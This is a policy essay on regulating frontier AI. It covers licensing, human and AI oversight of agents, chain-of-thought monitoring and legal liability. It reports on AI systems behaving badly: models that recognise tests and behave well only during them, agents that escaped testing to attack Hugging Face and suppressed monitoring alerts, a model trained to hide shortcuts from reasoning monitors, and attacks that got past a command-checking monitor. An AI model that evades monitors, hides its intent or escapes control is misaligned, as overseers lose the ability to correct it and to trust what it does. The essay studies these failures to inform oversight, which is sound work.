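Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft bill on 16 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess companies and their frontier models. Companies could pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. A judge in Washington would decide, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

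This puts the burden of proof on the government, while campaigners want it on the developer. When the evidence is thin, the side with that burden will usually lose. OpenAI, for example, released Astra after itself warning about the model's hacking abilities. Under Anthropic's draft, officials who doubted OpenAI's security controls would have had to persuade a judge that a catastrophe was imminent, whereas a licence such as the one in the Sanders–Casar bill would have required OpenAI to persuade officials that the controls were good enough.

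The reporting deadline is another weakness. Evaluators who find an imminent danger would have 72 hours to tell the department, but the 72 hours would start only when they completed their assessment. An evaluator who noticed something alarming in the first week of a four-month review might have no duty to report it until the end. The period should start when the evaluator first has good reason to believe the danger exists.

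*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make a dangerous model legally harder to block than it is today. Anthropic defended the proposals as sensible policies it had advocated since June. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, after the criticism, the company said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite that part.

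Six weeks later, Amodei's second essay on pacing proposed principles that went further than the draft by letting the government block training and internal use as well as release. If that is now the company's position, its lobbyists should be circulating a bill that includes those powers.

### The House after the midterms

The FRONTIER Act remains the most detailed House proposal on outside audits. When Democrats take control in January, they will have to choose which unfinished bills to revive. Casar has not explained who would test for recursive self-improvement under his "skinny bill", or what they would have to prove. Before the election, Lieu privately urged Democratic leaders to create a bipartisan select committee on AI if they won the House. Such a committee could question companies and evaluators under oath, though select committees usually can't send bills to the floor.

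Any House bill would also have to pass the Senate, where most legislation needs 60 votes, and then get Trump's signature. Compulsory testing is the most likely area of agreement between these proposals. They differ much more on the power to block a release, and both chambers will probably face a dispute over state laws.

### Licensing on the strength of a test

A licence is only as good as the evidence behind it, and a model that recognises a test can spoil that evidence. Suppose officials think there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model is dangerous. Their test catches 80 per cent of dangerous models, and harmless ones always pass. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to

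(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2 per cent.

Now suppose that half of all dangerous models recognise the test and behave well during it. The test then catches only 40 per cent of them, and after a pass the chance is still

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9) ≈ 6 per cent.

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but with them a licensing office that ignored the problem would judge a model to be about three times safer than it was. The office should also look at how the model behaved when staff used it for ordinary work, which Apollo plans to examine at OpenAI, among other things. A routine task has fewer signs of being a test, though the model may still classify it as one.

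The timing of the licence matters just as much. Requiring a licence to release would not have prevented the July attack, because OpenAI never planned to release the main model. Fortune (2026) reports that the day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to find out whether OpenAI's data was affected. A regulator waiting for an application to sell the model would have known even less. A company should need permission earlier, for example before it lets large numbers of agents run on a new model inside its own network. This would mean more applications and more delay for researchers, so it should apply only to models well beyond those officials have already examined.

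### Would licensing protect the biggest companies?

Large developers have asked for licensing before. OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023), sent to a US government agency, has a section on registration and licensing for highly capable models. Critics suspect that established companies like licences because they can afford lawyers and a long wait, while a new competitor may run out of money. Large companies can also influence the rules more easily.

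The usual reply is that a licence would apply only to the most advanced models, which small companies can't afford to train. The Senate draft has this limit, and Reuters named only Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as American companies that have such models. Testing also costs little compared with developing these models. METR's $400,000 in credits is 0.4 per cent of a $100 million development budget, though that leaves out its staff's time. The same amount would be 40 per cent of the budget for a start-up spending $1 million to adapt somebody else's model, which is a good reason to exempt such start-ups.

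This answers the objection about fees better than the one about delay. A company with a dozen products can wait three months for a decision, but a new company with one model may not survive the wait. The shortage of evaluators would make the wait longer, and METR and Apollo already work inside the biggest developers. Congress could set a deadline for each decision, scale the fees to revenue, and forbid evaluators to give existing clients priority. These measures would help the newcomers closest to the frontier, the ones a licence could seriously hurt.

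The suspicion that large developers want licensing for their own benefit is also less convincing than it was in 2023. Anthropic, one of the largest developers, didn't propose requiring a licence to release models when it drafted its own bill. It proposed evaluators that companies could pay and a test that the government would rarely be able to meet. If licensing mainly benefited companies like Anthropic, we would expect its bill to include a licence requirement.

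## Keeping humans in charge of systems that act

Tests and licences apply before people depend on a model. Once its agents are changing a company's files or choosing a patient's medicine, somebody has to supervise them. Hardly anyone objects to human oversight in principle, and Britain's proposed compact includes it, but the term covers several jobs, and people do some of them badly.

### Approving, watching and setting limits

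In the strictest arrangement, which engineers call a human in the loop, a person approves each action before the agent takes it. For example, a coding agent shows its user a command and waits for approval before running it. A careful reviewer can prevent any harm they recognise, but the agent can't work faster than the reviewer reads.

A person can instead watch the agent and step in when something looks wrong, as a driving instructor does with a second brake pedal. Engineers call this a human on the loop. This doesn't slow the agent down, so the person has to notice a problem and react before it does damage. That is realistic for a delivery robot moving at walking pace, but not for an agent that can delete a database in under a second.

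In the loosest arrangement, a person sets limits in advance and reviews samples of the work later. The limits might let an agent read customers' records but not change them, or spend up to $50 without asking. Nobody prevents individual mistakes within the limits, so the limits have to be tight enough that the organisation can tolerate one.

Many products combine these arrangements. A user might approve a plan, glance at the agent while it works, and check part of the result. Any of these would satisfy a law that requires only "human oversight", so a drafter has to specify which actions need which kind of oversight.

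### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed legal rule. Its Article 14 covers high-risk systems, a category that includes AI for certain listed purposes, such as hiring, credit scoring, policing, border control and running critical infrastructure. It also includes AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. The developer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, the overseer must be able to:

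- understand what the system can and cannot do, and spot malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, which is people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law can exempt police and border agencies from this two-person check.

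Article 14 leaves open how oversight is arranged. A bank could have an employee approve every loan refusal, or have one employee watch a dashboard covering thousands of them. The article also doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors the overseer catches. Asking people to stay aware of automation bias is a weak remedy, because knowing about a bias does not remove it. Most agents fall outside the article because it covers only high-risk systems, and a coding agent is not high-risk unless someone uses it for one of the listed purposes.

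No company has yet had to comply with these duties, so Europe has no record of enforcement to learn from. The duties were due to begin in August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for products. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

### Six hundred reviewers

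Suppose a company wants a person to approve everything that 1,200 agents do, the number on the message board in July. If each agent takes one action a minute, they take

1,200 × 60 = 72,000 actions an hour.

A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each action can check 120 an hour, so the company would need 600 reviewers working at any moment to check 72,000 actions an hour. To cover nights and weekends with 40-hour weeks, it would have to employ about 2,500. The real number would probably be higher, because agents often act more than once a minute and 30 seconds is not long to understand a piece of code.

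A company can reduce the work in several ways. In this table, the shares of risky and sampled actions are invented, but the false-alarm rate comes from a real AI monitor, described below.

| What people check | Actions an hour | Reviewers | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 72,000 | 600 | Most of the agents' speed |
| Only kinds of action that a rule marks as risky (2 per cent) | 1,440 | 12 | Protection against harm that nobody predicted |
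| A random sample (1 per cent) | 720 | 6 | The chance to prevent harm, and most isolated errors |
| Only what an AI monitor flags (false alarms on 0.4 per cent) | about 290 | 3 | Protection against whatever the monitor misses |

Reviewing only risky actions works when the danger lies in a single recognisable step, such as a payment or a deletion. It works less well when steps that look harmless add up to something dangerous. This kind of review might well have let through each message the agents posted while organising the July attack.

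Checking a random 1 per cent of an agent's actions gives a 1 per cent chance of catching any particular bad one. If the agent makes the same mistake 100 times, the chance of catching at least one instance rises to 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. Sampling is therefore a good way to find repeated mistakes but is likely to miss rare disasters, and it finds either only after the agent has acted.

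### Whether people catch the dangerous action

All these calculations assume that a reviewer who looks at a dangerous action will stop it. An experiment published in 1999 by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gives reason to doubt this. Students did a simulated flying task, some with a computer that usually alerted them when something needed attention. When the computer failed to flag an event, the students using it responded correctly about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without one. When it gave a wrong instruction, about 65 per cent followed it even though their instruments contradicted it.

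Trained professionals do better, but AI errors can still mislead them. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify mammograms after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made the suggestion wrong for 12 of the 40 images. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent, so a hospital that relied even on them to correct the AI would have missed more than half of its errors.

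The best recent figures on agents come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the agent's requests for permission. Most of these requests are harmless, so the approval rate alone does not show that users are careless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command.

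Testers refused only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. They refused about 17 per cent early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An AI check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The testers refused just six commands that the check would have allowed, so using both would have raised the share stopped only to 89.6 per cent.

Anthropic had a commercial reason to welcome this result, since it wanted to make the AI check the default and customers who use the check finish more work. The testers also had no project to lose, so ordinary users may be more careful. Evidence from real use also supports the result, but less strongly. Among sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those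 with the AI check. But users chose their mode, and may have chosen differently for different work.

People pay more attention to bigger questions. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes, against 3 per cent of its individual requests. Some of those rejections must be about taste rather than danger, but a person who rejects a plan has at least read it. An organisation would probably get more from a reviewer who judged five plans a day than from one who judged 500 commands.

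Users also turn off the checks themselves. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with all permission requests switched off. An earlier Anthropic study, reported by The Decoder, found that new users let the agent act without asking permission in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to more than 40 per cent among users with around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for beginners. They had moved from approving actions to watching the agent, which may be a sensible use of their attention as long as its mistakes unfold slowly enough to catch.

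### Handing the checks to another model

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains what replaces the requests. The agent may read and search files freely, and it may edit files inside the user's project because the user can inspect and undo those edits. Any other action goes to a second model, which checks it against the user's request and a list of more than 20 kinds of forbidden action. If the second model blocks an action, the agent has to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over.

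The second model reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot sway it toward a bad decision. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to post it on a public code-sharing site instead. The check blocked the post and prompted the user to decide what to do.

In a test on 10,000 real actions, the check wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless ones. On 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, it missed 17 per cent, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could be roughly 9 to 30 per cent. Usually the check had classified the action as dangerous but then treated something the user had said as permission. A user who writes "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to some code) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic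 has since strengthened the check with help from Apollo Research. Apollo's synthetic attacks got past it 12 per cent of the time before the changes and 7 per cent afterwards.

An AI monitor never tires and is clearly better than a person who approves everything, but it can fail in the same way every time. If the agents and the monitor are similar models, an argument or trick that works on an agent may also work on the monitor, and with 1,200 agents there are 1,200 chances for this to happen. People remain in charge of such a system only if they write the monitor's rules, slip dangerous cases into its work to see whether it reacts, and can overrule it. Anthropic still advises customers to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which is good advice provided such reviews are rare enough for people to take them seriously.

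### Reading the model's written reasoning

Current models usually write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read that too. This helps because commands alone are often ambiguous. An agent that copies a file might be making a backup or preparing to steal it, and its reasoning may show which. The agents behind the July break-in wrote openly about it in their reasoning.

Later models may not be as open. thezvi explains in *The Most Forbidden Technique* that when a developer penalises bad intentions in a model's reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty either by no longer misbehaving or by misbehaving without writing about it. Under enough training pressure, models learn to hide their intent, and the developer loses a way of detecting it.

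*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which this happened by accident, because a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. During the run, open talk of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes at length.

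If shortcuts rose in line with those signs, then for every 100 at the start, 11 of them unmentioned in the reasoning, there were 126 at the end, about 46 of them unmentioned. Unmentioned shortcuts had roughly quadrupled, yet someone who monitored only the reasoning would have reported a large improvement. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, open talk of shortcuts stayed about the same, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The result comes from one small run, which did not feed into any model Google released.

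Other developers have made the same kind of mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error let Anthropic's graders see the reasoning in about 8 per cent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview ("CoT" is short for chain of thought, or written reasoning). The same error had affected two earlier models. Redwood suggests that checking 100 random samples would probably have revealed it, since the chance of drawing 100 unaffected samples is 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000. A smaller error in one of those earlier models affected fewer than one episode in 10,000, so 100 samples would have had at most a 1 per cent chance of revealing it. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt suspects that these accidents are not the main reason Anthropic's models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do.

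The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked how easy it is to monitor new models before their release. Its report of 2 December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than expected. Developers should therefore treat written reasoning as a useful extra source of warnings but not rely on it alone. Anthropic's check on commands complements it, because a model that hides its intentions still has to act, and the check can block the action without reading the reasoning. However, an agent whose individual actions all look innocent could get past that check. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail in this situation too, when the reasoning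 is the main clue.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

Oversight can also start strict and loosen as evidence accumulates. On 5 October 2026 Nolla Health, a start-up, announced that Utah had authorised its AI to issue new prescriptions for acne without a visit to a doctor. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the pilot lasts a year and that the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review by physicians. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

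Acne is a good place to try this. The limits are tight, a wrong cream seldom does lasting harm, and patients can see whether it works. Utah's earlier pilot with Doctronic was bolder, because its AI renews prescriptions for 192 drugs, including treatments for diabetes and depression. Fortune reported that physicians warned it put patients at risk. Accounts differ on how doctors check the renewals. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says that doctors review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* says they review the first 250 renewals of each class of drug and then sample about 10 per cent. Counting by class is better, because otherwise common drugs could use up the quota before anyone had seen the AI handle a rare one.

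Published descriptions of the acne pilot tie each stage to a number of patients. But reaching the 100th patient shows only that the service has customers, so results should decide whether the doctors step back. These conditions are one possibility:

| Stage | Result that should allow the next stage | Result that should tighten review |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor approves first (patients 1 to 100) | No serious errors, and the doctor disagrees with the AI no more often than two doctors disagree with each other | A serious error, which restarts the count once engineers have fixed the cause |
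| Doctor reviews afterwards (patients 101 to 500) | No serious errors, and side effects no more common than under human prescribers | A serious error, which returns that treatment to approval in advance |
| Doctor checks a weekly sample (from patient 501) | None, as this is the last stage | A serious error, a rise in complaints, or a major update to the AI |

A serious error might be prescribing a pregnant patient a retinoid cream that is unsafe in pregnancy, or treating an infection as acne. By a rule of thumb for trials without a failure, the serious error rate could still be up to about 3 per cent after 100 correct prescriptions, and up to about 0.6 per cent after 500. An update to the AI should restart at least part of the process, because the doctors' approvals apply to the old version.

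The record is also reliable only if the doctors check carefully. If five of the first 100 prescriptions were wrong, and doctors caught errors at the 13.6 per cent rate of Anthropic's testers, there would be a 48 per cent chance that they caught none and the record looked perfect. Doctors should do much better because they have their own licences to protect, but the mammogram study is a reason not to assume it. It would help if doctors chose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice, and if Utah added invented patients with deliberately wrong prescriptions to measure how many the doctors catch. Somebody should also follow up with real patients, because a doctor who sees only the photographs and answers that the AI saw may make the same mistake.

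### Control, or someone to blame

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. The draft requires a model to accept shutdown, and to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

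In July, a model that followed this last requirement of Microsoft's code would have reported that it could not do OpenAI's impossible tasks. But training could undo the rule unless Microsoft's graders also rewarded honest reports of failure. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and it plans a revised version to guide development from 2027.

The code regulates how the model behaves towards the person in charge, but critics of human oversight worry more about how the organisation treats that person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The operator shields the company from blame, much as a car's crumple zone shields the passengers in a crash.

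In 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at a phone. Investigators found that Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving, stopped sending a second operator, and done little to check that the remaining one was paying attention. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had neglected her job, but Uber had designed a job that people are known to do badly. Whoever should be legally responsible for such failures, a company that expects the operator to take the blame has less reason to improve the design.

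The legal scholar Ben Green made a broader version of this argument in 2022, after examining 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies require, and that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable. He proposed requiring agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. That would put the burden of proof where campaigners want it, and Anthropic's experiment could be a model for that evidence.

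Microsoft's code and Green's objection are compatible. Models need to be obedient because even an alert overseer can't control a system that ignores them. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued in October that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model in the middle of a task, according to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (October 2026). But a person who has to approve 120 actions an hour will rarely know when to stop the model, and one whose manager complains about every delay may be afraid to stop it even when they know they should. When Microsoft revises the code, it could require organisations that use its models to cap the number of decisions per reviewer, publish how many planted errors reviewers catch, and promise not to penalise anyone for stopping a system that turns out to have been working properly.

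## Holding developers to account after harm

When supervision fails and an AI system hurts someone, courts and regulators have to decide who pays and whether to punish anyone. They can hold a developer responsible in several ways, each of which requires different proof.

| Route | What someone has to prove | Why AI makes it hard |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator's fine | The developer broke a specific rule, whether or not anyone suffered | The rule may not cover what happened |
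| Public prosecutor's civil suit | The developer's business practices were unlawful, unfair or misleading, or endangered the public | Courts have little experience of applying these general laws to AI tests |
| Private claim for negligence | The developer was careless, and this caused a foreseeable loss | Nobody may know why the model acted as it did |
| Criminal charge | A person or company did a forbidden act with a guilty state of mind, beyond reasonable doubt | The developer may not have wanted or known what its agent did |
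| Insurance claim | The policy covers the loss | Insurers have few past losses to go on and may exclude AI |

### Foreseeability, causation and blame

Harm is foreseeable if a reasonable developer would have expected harm of that general kind. A developer that sets agents to hack test programs can expect that one of them might hack something else, even though nobody predicted that 1,200 agents would organise themselves on a message board.

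Causation is harder to prove. A claimant usually has to show that proper care would, more likely than not, have prevented the harm. A model can act differently each time it runs, so an expert might have to repeat the task many times with and without the missing safeguard. Suppose an agent does damage in 30 of 100 runs without the safeguard and 12 of 100 with it. The safeguard prevents 18 of every 30 harmful runs, or 60 per cent, which is more than the half required. If the agent still did damage in 18 runs with the safeguard, the figure would be 40 per cent and the claimant would probably lose. Few claimants could run this experiment, because the developer controls the model. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI blocked even its own researchers from accessing the main model involved.

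A developer might also argue that the AI acted by itself. Since January 2026 California law has ruled out that defence, though developers can still dispute foreseeability and causation. In a similar Canadian case, Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about a discount, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal rejected that argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay about C$800.

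Contracts can also shift the cost of harm. OpenAI's consumer terms have limited its liability to $100 or what the customer paid over the previous year, whichever is greater. Terms like these don't bind a stranger whom an AI agent attacks. But a developer's contract with a hospital could make the hospital pay for a patient's claim. The developer would then have less reason to fix the model, even though it is best able to do so.

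### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and the foundation that controls it over the July attack. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two general laws. The state's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state doesn't have to show that anybody lost money. The law of public nuisance covers conduct that unreasonably harms or endangers a considerable number of people. Suing under these laws avoids the gap in California's frontier AI law, which state officials had decided did not require OpenAI to report the attack.

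Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He argues that OpenAI knew that its models could find new security flaws and carry out attacks unaided, and that they sometimes behaved destructively or deceptively to finish a task. It still removed the safeguards it puts on its products and tested the models in an environment with exploitable flaws. In the weeks before the attack, it missed or ignored signs that agents had got out. Bonta also says OpenAI misled people by assuring them that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight.

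The foreseeability argument looks strong, since OpenAI has admitted leaving off the protections and one of its teams saw forbidden internet access in May. The nuisance claim is less certain because the attack did little measurable damage. State courts also disagree about how far nuisance law extends. California courts used it to make paint companies pay for removing lead paint from homes, but Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to apply it to a maker of opioid painkillers.

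Bonta therefore emphasizes continuing danger. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. It also reported in October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The count is hard to interpret without knowing what happened each time. OpenAI says most cases were low severity, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), while Bonta complains that the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

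Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up any profits from the risky practices. According to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the state seemed to be singling it out over a problem that all the major AI companies had found. This is a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but a poor defence, because American courts have accepted since the 1930s that a whole industry can be careless. In a famous case, a court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, although few tugs had them.

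A defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint. OpenAI could argue that neither law applies and ask the judge to dismiss the case. If that fails, the state can demand internal emails and test records and question executives under oath. The public might learn more from that stage than from the final judgment, which could be years away if the two sides don't settle.

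### What the internal warnings add

The emails may matter a great deal. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reported that two employees had written to top executives months before the attack because they worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the newspaper's account, reproduced in Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026), the reply was that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures. OpenAI says it takes every report seriously.

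American judges sometimes decide whether someone was negligent by comparing the cost of a precaution with the chance of harm multiplied by its size. If monitoring costs $1 million and an escape would do $20 million of damage, skipping the monitoring is negligent once the chance of an escape exceeds 5 per cent. A warning makes it much harder for executives to say that they reasonably thought the chance was tiny, and these warnings also named the missing precaution. OpenAI's own conclusion that monitoring the agents' reasoning would have given staff early warning could help a claimant prove causation.

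Other warnings would help a claimant less. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that staff had concerns before ChatGPT launched in 2022. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of the Reuters investigation, the concerns were about access to code, research documents and internal tools, and OpenAI disputes the criticism. These concerns suggest that security was weak, but not that anyone expected agents to break out. Large companies also receive many warnings that come to nothing, and a jury will mostly hear about the ones that came true.

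Marcus expects high punitive damages, which courts add to punish a defendant. He compares the case to the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car with a fuel tank prone to catching fire. I expect a smaller award for the July attack, even if the jury is angry. The judge in the best-known Pinto case cut the punitive award from $125 million to $3.5 million, and the US Supreme Court has since said that such awards should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If Hugging Face's losses were $2 million, the limit would be under $20 million.

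Companies may learn to avoid putting warnings in writing. Courts could discourage this by giving a company credit when its records show that it investigated a warning and acted on it.

### Chatbots and violent users

Most current lawsuits over deployed AI concern chatbots. On 1 June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and, personally, its CEO, Sam Altman, partly over a shooting at Florida State University that killed two people. The accused gunman had allegedly used ChatGPT. The ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* lists claims for negligence, strict liability (which needs no proof of carelessness) and public nuisance.

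Florida's difficulties are almost the opposite of California's. The harm is terrible and obvious, but a person chose to commit it, and OpenAI can argue that he would have done so anyway. Such a case would be stronger if OpenAI knew about the particular user. In a private suit in California, a woman alleges that OpenAI knew her stalker was dangerous, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. British Columbia has sued over a school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT.

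In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue Character.AI, a chatbot company, over her 14-year-old son's suicide, and treated the app as a product for her claims about its design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused his death. Also in May 2025, a judge in Georgia rejected a radio host's libel claim against OpenAI over an accusation that ChatGPT had invented. OpenAI had warned users about errors, the journalist who saw the accusation didn't believe it, and the host had lost nothing. The rulings suggest that claims about a chatbot's design can get past the first stage of a lawsuit, but that claimants still need a real loss.

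### Charging individuals

Florida also opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over the shooting. To convict someone of helping a murderer, prosecutors generally have to show that the person meant to help, and probably nobody at OpenAI did. A manslaughter conviction can rest on extreme carelessness instead, but prosecutors would still have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the carelessness caused the deaths.

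Hacking laws raise a similar problem because they usually punish people who knowingly enter a computer without permission. OpenAI's staff told the agents to hack, but not to hack Hugging Face. A legal non-profit is testing this point in a civil suit under California's computer-crime law. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", according to Bot Mutiny.

Legislators could borrow a stricter rule from food law. In 1975 the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse, because he had the authority to prevent the problem and had not done so. He was fined $250. Prosecutors applying a rule like that would need to know who was in charge. According to 杨 (2026), in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, OpenAI employees said that its president, Brockman, and its head of information security, Dane Stuckey, made most day-to-day security decisions,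 and that Altman was not deeply involved. Personal liability might make executives more careful, but it could also encourage them to leave dangerous decisions to junior staff.

### Fines against the size of the company

Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025, and its revenue was running at more than $20 billion a year by the end of that year. The American fines are tiny even compared with these figures, which are probably too low now. The last column shows what each fine would be if scaled down to a household with $500,000.

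| Law | Highest fine | Equivalent for the household |
|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law | $1 million per violation | $1 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $3 million for each later violation | $3 |
| EU AI Act | 3 per cent of turnover, or about $600 million | $600 |

Suppose a company could earn an extra $100 million by skipping a required safety step and releasing a model early. A $1 million fine would not deter it, even if the fine were certain. A $600 million fine would deter it only if the chance of paying were above one in six. Fines proportional to revenue are therefore better, as long as regulators are willing to impose them.

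California's older consumer law could cost OpenAI far more than its AI law. The maximum penalty under the Unfair Competition Law is $2,500 per violation, so nearly everything depends on what the judge counts:

- 80 losses of control would cost at most $200,000
- 700 agents attacking Hugging Face would cost $1.75 million
- misleading one million Californian customers would cost $2.5 billion

The last of these is plausible. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. Florida is asking for up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). A court order that stopped a training run could cost more than any of these penalties.

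### Does liability come too late?

The main objection to relying on lawsuits is that nobody can sue after human extinction, and even a smaller catastrophe could cause more damage than any company can pay for. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid would cost the United States about $16 trillion. If an AI system helped someone start an equally costly pandemic, selling OpenAI for $500 billion would cover about 3 per cent of the cost. Because a company can't lose more than it owns, the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes.

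Supporters of liability reply that it works in advance, because companies take care to avoid being sued. Strict liability strengthens this effect because claimants don't have to prove that the developer was careless. From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply a version of strict liability to new software products, including AI. Claimants must still prove a defect and causation, but judges may presume either one when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. Only individuals can claim, and the product must be on the market, so the law would not have helped Hugging Face.

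Strict liability doesn't help when a company cannot pay. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts should award extra damages for smaller accidents that could have been catastrophes. If one in every 1,000 incidents like July's would lead to a $1 trillion disaster, the developer would pay an extra $1 billion for each one. Companies would then pay for the risk while they still exist. But nobody knows whether the right figure is one in 1,000 or one in a million, and the Supreme Court limits punitive damages, so legislators would probably have to authorise such large awards.

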